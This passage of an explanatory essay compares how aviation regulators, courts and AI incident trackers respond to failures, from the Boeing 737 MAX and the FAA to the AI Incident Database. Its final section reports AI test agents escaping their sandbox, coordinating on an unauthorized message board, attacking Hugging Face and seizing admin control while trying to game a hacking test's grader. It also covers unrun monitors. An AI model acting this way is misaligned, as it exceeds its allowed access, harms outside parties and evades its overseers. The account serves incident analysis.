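No rule specifically required Boeing to pass these concerns on, and the information it did share went to different parts of the FAA. A team of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA later found that the FAA had known about MCAS only in fragments. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular features of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, except that Boeing had deliberately played down MCAS.

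Boeing also knew that a related warning did not work on most MAX aircraft. It was supposed to alert pilots whenever the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display, fewer than 20 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, and neither of the aircraft that crashed had a working alert.

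### 132 days between the crashes

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and on the next flight MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches. The next crew therefore took off with the same faulty sensor and no record of how their colleagues had saved the aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

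On November 6, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin. The FAA followed the next day with an emergency directive. Both told pilots to use an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving without a command. Neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it was not in the pilots' manuals and might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that the directive's long list of symptoms did not help pilots recognize an MCAS failure, which looked different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. On November 10, after many airlines had asked for details, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of.

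The FAA then estimated the danger, using a method that FAA's *TARAM Handbook* describes as a way to calculate risk when safety problems arise in aircraft already in service. In simplified form, the calculation was:

expected crashes = sensor failures that trigger MCAS × share of crews that fail to recover

The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to recover, and predicted that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts that lifetime at 30 years and the expected deaths at more than 2,900, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the lifetime at 45 years. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the estimated death rate was nearly 27 times the FAA's limit.

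The result depended most on the assumption that 99 percent of crews would recover. At 90 percent, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes. The FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor. One crashed, and the other needed a third pilot to recover. Two flights are too few to give a failure rate, and neither crew had seen the new directive, but they offered little support for a 99 percent success rate.

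The prediction of 15 crashes was not an obvious reason to ground the aircraft, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet many times larger than the one in service. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet accumulated only about 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes. Roughly calculated, the FAA's figures implied a slightly over 1 percent chance that another MAX would crash in that time. The chance would have been about 11 percent if one crew in ten failed. The FAA decided that the directive would keep the risk acceptable until July 2019, by which time it expected Boeing to have new software ready.

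Officials also considered pilots part of the safety system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that the reliance on one sensor and the other problems discovered after the Lion Air crash had not alarmed him, because the design counted on pilots to step in. Boeing officials had told American Airlines pilots much the same in November 2018, and predicted that new software would take about six weeks. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the crash to two congressmen as a "one-off." That month, a draft internal FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

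By December 2018, 189 people had died, and the FAA had already concluded that MCAS needed a new design. It chose to accept a known danger for a limited time, relying on a weak estimate to decide that the danger was small enough. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same software, increasing the number of aircraft at risk by more than half. The FAA's decision was not quite normalization of deviance, which usually depends on nothing terrible having happened yet.

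According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA later declined to discuss its December 2018 assessment with the independent National Academies panel reviewing its risk method, although that assessment was the reason for the review. The panel made 13 recommendations for improving the method.

### How other countries acted before the FAA

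On March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify any action. By the end of the next day, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA said that evening that it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." The regulators had much the same information but placed the burden of proof differently. The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had the same cause, while the others would not let the aircraft fly until someone had ruled out a shared cause.

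The FAA changed its position on March 13. Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part found in the wreckage indicated that the flaps were up, one of the conditions for MCAS to activate. Bahrami told Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the order at 3 p.m.

The FAA attributed the order to this new evidence and to improved satellite data. The timing supports that explanation, but it is also consistent with outside pressure, since Canada had already acted and the FAA was the last major regulator to let the aircraft fly. By then the FAA could not have kept most of the fleet in the air, because US airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft and other countries could ground the rest without its permission. No regulator took similar action for the Therac-25's users until the FDA and its Canadian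 counterpart acted together in 1987.

### The redesign of MCAS

The new version of MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing had already built similar safeguards into an earlier MCAS for the KC-46, a military refueling tanker.

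| | KC-46 tanker | MAX before the crashes | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, compared with each other |
| Activations | One at a time, without repeats | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One for each high-angle event |
| Power over the stabilizer | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited so that the column can overcome it |

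The theory of policy windows emphasizes solutions that exist before a crisis, and Boeing was already producing a tanker with the safeguards the MAX lacked. The tanker also weakens the argument that Boeing could not have foreseen the problem, although the committee does not explain why the MAX's designers left the safeguards out.

The fix took much longer than six weeks because reviewers kept finding other faults. In January 2020, the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update. In April, Boeing reported another software problem, unrelated to MCAS, that could cause a runaway stabilizer. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. Its directive required the new software, a working alert for sensor disagreement and changes to wiring near the tail, although that wiring had played no part in the crashes. Pilots also had to train in a simulator,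 which Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

### The 2020 certification law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020. It repealed provisions of a 2018 law in which Congress had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf. The Act also makes it illegal to interfere with these employees' work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, almost 40 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. FAA staff can no longer receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines and must wait a year before supervising the oversight of a former employer.

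The rules on disclosure seem to have been written with MCAS in mind. Manufacturers must tell the FAA how certain automated systems work, how they can fail, and whether the aircraft needs software to handle acceptably. They must keep reporting as they learn more, and the FAA can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Pilots' manuals must describe automated flight controls and what to do when they go wrong. If these rules had existed in 2016, Boeing could not lawfully have kept MCAS out of the manual.

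The Act bars the FAA from delegating certain safety assessments until the agency has checked the assumptions about human factors, meaning how pilots notice and respond to what a machine does. This directly addresses the four-second response time. The Act also orders research on how pilots interact with automated systems and a review of the FAA's risk method.

Congress kept delegation, and critics could reasonably ask why. US aviation regulators have used private inspectors since the 1920s, and the FAA office in Seattle that mainly oversees Boeing had only about 40 employees. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was appropriate and effective, and that making Boeing certify the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made the plane safer. The department's inspector general was less confident, warning in February 2021 that even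 after reforms, the FAA might not be able to protect Boeing's delegated staff from pressure or identify the most serious risks. Neither assessment is conclusive, but the Act does at least follow from what the investigators found, which is Birkland's test for real learning.

One of the reforms was a rule that the FAA had started work on in 2014. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards throughout the company. The FAA had still not proposed the rule when the Act ordered it to finish within about two years. It issued the rule in April 2024, more than a year late.

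### Congress moves a deadline

The first serious challenge to the Act concerned one of its deadlines. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots see which of several warnings matters most. The requirement was relevant because both MAX crews had faced a confusing set of alarms. Two new versions of the aircraft, the MAX-7 and MAX-10, lacked such a system and were not ready in time.

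Congress changed the rule that December. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), it now applies only to designs that manufacturers submitted on or after December 27, 2020, which exempts both versions. In return, Congress required two other improvements for every MAX, including those already flying. One is a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other data and so provides a third value to compare with the two sensors' readings. The other lets pilots shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

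The exchange was partly a retreat, but it extended the safety improvements to every MAX that airlines already owned, which the original rule would not have covered. The new deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the MAX-10. Newly built aircraft must have the improvements one year after certification, and no MAX can fly without them three years after certification. The MAX-10 was still awaiting certification in December 2025, seven years after the Lion Air crash, so neither deadline had a date. Any delay to the MAX-10 also delays the improvements for passengers on older versions.

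The MAX-7 is better evidence that the Act still mattered. The FAA (2026) certified it on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency says it did or directly checked much of the work on flight controls, crew alerts and human factors. Before approving the aircraft, it required changes to the flight-control software and alerts to meet the Act's requirements and accident investigators' recommendations. Boeing also had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

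### The door plug and the criminal case

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX-9 shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to secure it were missing. The FAA grounded MAX-9s with the same kind of panel the day after the blowout. This was a striking change from 2018, when it left the MAX flying after 189 deaths, although a panel that falls off is much easier to recognize as the aircraft's fault than a loss of control.

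Whitaker (2024), then the FAA's administrator, told Congress in *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan* that inspections had revealed unacceptable problems in Boeing's quality system. The FAA limited MAX production, put more inspectors in the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan. The plan had to respond to an expert panel created by the 2020 Act, so that part of the law was working.

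Still, the accident exposed a gap in the reforms, which concentrated on how Boeing designed aircraft and what it told the FAA. The door plug failed because of a manufacturing mistake: workers had not put back the bolts. The Act had also tried to improve safety management throughout the company, but three years later the FAA was still asking Boeing to encourage employees to speak up without fear.

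The criminal case did less to hold Boeing to its promises. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Boeing was to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to customers who had bought the MAX, and $500 million into a fund for the victims' families. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

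In May 2024, four months after the door plug failure, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. Boeing paid a great deal of money but was not convicted.

### Boeing gets its authority back

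The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Each new aircraft needs one of these certificates, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing kept its wider delegated authority to carry out certification work for the FAA, and the FAA renewed that authority for three years in May 2025.

Boeing regained the power to issue certificates in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, their inspections produced comparable findings about production quality, according to the FAA (2026). On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

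Supporters can argue that Boeing earned this trust. The FAA waited more than six years, compared Boeing's work with its own, and expanded the company's role only after seeing the results. It also said that inspectors would have more time to look for problems earlier in production, when they are easier to correct. The FAA can also reverse the decision, since it has already withdrawn this authority twice.

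Skeptics can call the FAA's decision erosion. The agency was assessing the success of its own oversight, and its announcement summarized the results without giving the figures. Boeing also knew during those eight months that inspectors were comparing its work with theirs, which gave it good reason to be careful. By ending the alternating weeks, the FAA ended the comparison that had justified its decision. It still inspects and audits the factories, but it will be harder to notice if Boeing's standards slowly fall below the FAA's.

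Giving the certificates back to Boeing is reasonable if production quality has improved as much as the FAA says. They would not have prevented either crash, because both aircraft matched the design that the FAA had approved. The May 2025 renewal of Boeing's wider authority matters more to the risk of another dangerous design like MCAS, and production data can't show whether Boeing's delegated staff are now free to challenge one. The FAA's direct work on the MAX-7 is encouraging, but a less notorious aircraft would be a better test, because the MAX-7 received years of unusual scrutiny after the crashes.

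## The AI Incident Database: which recorded failures changed anything

Boeing had a regulator that could ground its aircraft and investigators who could examine the wreckage. Most AI systems have neither. One of the main public records of their failures is the AI Incident Database, a small nonprofit project that collects news stories and other public reports of harm involving AI. Some of the failures it lists, including two driverless car crashes, led to new rules or to a company losing its permit. Others kept recurring, such as lawyers citing court cases that AI had invented and police arresting the wrong person after a false facial recognition match.

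Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because, unlike in aviation, nobody kept a shared record of them. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor directs, now runs the database.

### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a public report through an online form. A human editor decides whether it describes an incident, then opens a new numbered entry or adds the report to an existing one. Each entry names the alleged developer of the system, the deployer (whoever put it to use) and the people harmed.

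Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define an incident in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The definition includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and is broad enough to cover a flash crash caused by a trading algorithm. The database's editors rely on published accounts and do not investigate events themselves, so many incident titles contain the word "allegedly" or "reportedly".

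Entries in the database vary enormously in scale. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and some of their children ended up in foster care. Editors could treat that as one incident or as one for each family, and nobody knows exactly when it began or ended.

A small group makes these decisions. The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come next, with 156 between them. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and offers sponsors from the compliance industry direct input into the database's development. Their support may keep the database running, but that influence could also make the record less independent.

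### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1828.

These figures measure reporting as well as harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

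recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use triples while harms per use fall by half, the count rises by 50 percent even though each use has become safer. If journalists then cover twice as many of the harms, the count doubles.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The researchers calculated only a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. The AI Incident Database had two matching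 entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

Driverless cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those collision reports with the database's entries. The monthly totals had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15 percent of the time, against 10 percent expected by chance. The sources don't cover quite the same crashes, since the database also includes Teslas and crashes outside California. But McGregor is an author of both studies, so these doubts about the database come from people who want it to succeed.

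Editors' choices also create apparent trends. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed false videos around an election there and searched back through local news. Another records the wrongful arrest of a Maryland woman in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, but the warning is easy to miss. The database's blog described deepfake fraud (fraud using realistic AI-made images, video or voices) as "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported this as a study's finding.

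The database is much better at showing that a kind of failure has happened again than at showing how common it is. Knowing that a failure happened again is enough to ask what people did after the first one.

### Who responds after an AI failure

News reports rarely explain how a system failed in enough detail to help engineers, so Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the database to study what people did after a failure. They sorted all 962 incidents recorded by March 10, 2025, according to who had been harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then examined the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response, and compared similar incidents with and without a response.

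The database's editors started tagging responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. They tagged 163 reports, but only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn from. In many of the other reports, a company was answering a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else. After a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, for example, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

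Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organization had developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes.

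This finding is weaker than it looks because the sample is small, and when nobody knows who made a deepfake, any response has to come from someone else. Editors had tagged statements by victims, parents and politicians, so the percentages reflect public demand for action more than any company's acceptance of blame.

That demand can still change the law. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Parents organized, and a 14-year-old student who said she was one of the victims lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025. A month later, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The law can punish the person who posts an image, but it cannot withdraw the software used to make it.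 Atherton's list from the summer of 2026 includes two cases under the act.

When a large technology company's own product harmed its users, the response usually depended on outside pressure. Richards and colleagues found seven such incidents that drew a response. In three, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature.

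### Why the founder thinks the effort has stalled

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident databases and share the data. In June 2026, after eight years of work, McGregor wrote that the effort was "likely at an impasse" unless its supporters accepted political realities.

The obstacle for companies is liability. A frank account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but lawyers suing the company can also demand to see it and use it in their case. McGregor thinks this risk is growing, and points to a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. For governments, the problem is that collecting evidence of harm could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Collecting reports of security flaws is easier because companies already cooperate on security.

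McGregor proposes that lawyers inside companies review incidents and turn them into engineering requirements without creating records that increase the company's liability. McGregor also proposes that governments start by collecting only AI security incidents and expand to other harms later. A bill introduced in Congress that month would create a path to federal reporting.

The plan is realistic about incentives, but it gives up much of the original aim. If lawyers keep the details private, a company may fix its own product while its competitors repeat the mistake, and its customers may hear as little about the failure as the Therac-25 hospitals did. Starting with security would also leave out wrongful arrests and most invented citations, because nobody attacked the system in those cases.

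Aviation has another way to reduce the conflict. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions. US law bars the use of its reports on an accident's cause in civil suits for damages, but families can still sue using other evidence. The NTSB also investigates some road crashes, which is partly why the best-known driverless car accident left a much fuller record than most AI failures.

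### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

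Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, much as AECL had removed the Therac-25's independent interlocks. This left a human operator as the last safeguard, and the operator was looking at a phone.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash, and the company stopped testing everywhere. Before it resumed testing that December, it removed the braking delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, so the crash's longer-term effects have to be found outside the company. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

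The investigation produced lessons that news stories could not have provided. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used public reports, including official ones, to identify 24 sources of risk behind the crash, from the software to Uber's organization. But the NTSB can only recommend changes. In November 2019 it urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit safety assessments of their automated cars. NHTSA left the assessments voluntary.

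### A federal duty to report crashes

NHTSA eventually required companies to report crashes through its Standing General Order of June 2021. The order covered automated cars and cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them or face fines. The Tempe crash was probably only part of the reason for the order, which came three years later, since several people had also died in Teslas using Autopilot by then.

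The order's first major test came on October 2, 2023, in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then directed it to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video either, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

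NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for its incomplete reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

Abraham and colleagues argue that regulators can influence driverless cars because a few known companies run them under government permits: "When a regulator called, someone answered." Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account, but the DMV had a second source of information and could suspend the company's permit. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

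In June 2025, NHTSA revised its order to give companies five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report automated-car crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage, or driver-assistance crashes in which the only reportable consequence was a towed vehicle. NHTSA presented this as cutting unnecessary paperwork. Any minimum level of harm for mandatory reporting involves a trade-off between paperwork and information, and a five-day deadline probably makes little difference to a long investigation. The revision seems to have fixed some problems with the order, but NHTSA also gave up some early warnings, as the FDA did when it set aside malfunction reports.

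Some local authorities act after much less harm. On November 9, 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service until it had investigated the cause and confirmed the bus was safe, according to a notice republished by the AI Incident Database.

### Invented citations after Mata v. Avianca

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. They had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the airline's lawyers could not find the cases. Reporters around the world covered the fine, so lawyers had ample warning.

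The failure kept recurring. By the end of 2025, a separate list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained hundreds of court decisions dealing with invented citations or similar AI errors. At least nine entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 concern false citations or other AI errors in court documents. They include filings by the prominent firms Sullivan & Cromwell and Boies Schiller. In one Indian case, a tribunal itself reportedly relied on precedents that did not exist.

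Abraham and colleagues' explanation for driverless cars only partly applies here. The lawyers are easy to identify, they need a license to practice, and they already had a duty to check what they filed. A judge can punish them immediately, but usually deals with one filing at a time, after the mistake, and has no authority over the company that made the chatbot. A fine in New York doesn't change the software other lawyers use, whereas the DMV could take Cruise's whole driverless fleet off California's roads with one decision.

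Courts have tried broader rules, with mixed results. Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed requiring such a certificate in 2023 but dropped the idea in 2024. Penalties have also become harsher. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring people.

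These responses still rely on a busy person to check the work. Filing software that rejected citations to nonexistent cases would be closer to an interlock, although it would miss false quotations from real cases. The lists could be growing because far more lawyers now use AI and because judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, so they don't prove that lawyers have become more careless. The error rate per filing could have fallen.

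### Facial recognition arrests and Detroit's reform

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software returns people who look similar, and the right person may not be among them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several people arrested after false matches, tracks known cases. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, counted at least seven such arrests in the United States by April 2024. Two years later, ACLU of Georgia's *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* put the number at 14 or more. By June 2026, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* had described Robert Dillon as the fifteenth.

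The increase partly reflects late discovery. Kimberlee Williams, the Maryland woman whose case became widely known in 2026, had been arrested in 2021. The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that software prompted their arrest. The harm can be severe even when prosecutors drop the charges. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a false match by police in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

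Many police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and look for other evidence. Wessler argues that the extra steps can make matters worse. For example, officers may put the matched person's photograph in a lineup. The software chose that person for resembling the suspect, and a witness may choose them for the same reason. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the match but is not independent of it.

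Detroit changed its rules after three such arrests. In January 2020, its police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and accused him of stealing watches from a shop. They had relied on a false facial recognition match and a lineup. Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

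This rule is a better control than a warning because it blocks the sequence that led to Williams's arrest, and a federal court can enforce it for four years. Richards and colleagues were less impressed by the public response they found in the database, which they noted promised more safeguards while insisting on the technology's benefits. Those positions are compatible, and the settlement lets the police keep using the software as long as they do more to confirm a match.

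The reform also complicates McGregor's account of liability. The threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from recording their failures, but in Detroit a lawsuit let one victim negotiate new rules that a court could enforce. Detroit had one police department, a plaintiff willing to spend years on the case and an organization that could pay for it, so the city could change without waiting for Congress or the software's developer.

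But the settlement binds only Detroit. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and the ACLU of Maryland lists nine states where police are known to have made wrongful arrests after false matches. Florida police arrested Dillon in August 2024, two months after Detroit settled. The court's power to enforce the agreement expires in 2028, and the department will then decide whether to keep the rules.

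## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and its investigation

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to pass a test of hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models attacking an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish.

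The incident left a much fuller record than most entries in the AI Incident Database. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the investigators worked inside OpenAI on terms that needed the company's agreement, which limited what they could learn.

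### An attack that could not have raised the score

The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure everything the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

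Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but agents that were stuck on a task began exchanging messages and gained access to the internet. In the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

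Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could work out the correct answer to any of their tasks. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Covino and colleagues shared the view in most early reports that the models were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The difference matters for prevention because guarding the answers more carefully would not remove the second motive.

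### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI's August account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and unauthorized internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access the same day |
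| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Other sources place the beginning later. Covino and colleagues date the first attempted escape to around July 9 and OpenAI's discovery to July 18 or 19. OpenAI's later account dates the first unauthorized internet access to May 26, so July 9 was at most the start of the episode that ended at Hugging Face. Sources also disagree on how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* spreads them over July 9 to 13, while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts them within two and a half days.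 The longer period may include preparations.

In all of these accounts, Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realized this four days after Hugging Face publicly described the attack. In the meantime, agents had moved deeper into OpenAI's network and taken administrator control of a research cluster.

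OpenAI should have had an easier job than Hugging Face, because it held transcripts in which the agents wrote out their reasoning, often openly, while Hugging Face had to work from traces on its own systems. But OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, about nine days earlier than the alert the team actually received. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior.

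The warning signs in May had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage, who did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the faults they knew of and resumed testing, much as the hospital in Tyler put its Therac-25 back into service after checking for the wrong fault. This looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than normalization of deviance, since the leaders knew too little about the agents' behavior to have come to accept it.

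A less watchful victim might not have noticed the attack. Anthropic, another AI company, later found that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It reached two of the three affected organizations and said that neither had detected the activity. The essay *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about the failures inside OpenAI only because its agents attacked another company. That may be too strong, since OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned its own systems and would presumably have started an investigation anyway, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have published the results.

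### Six days at OpenAI

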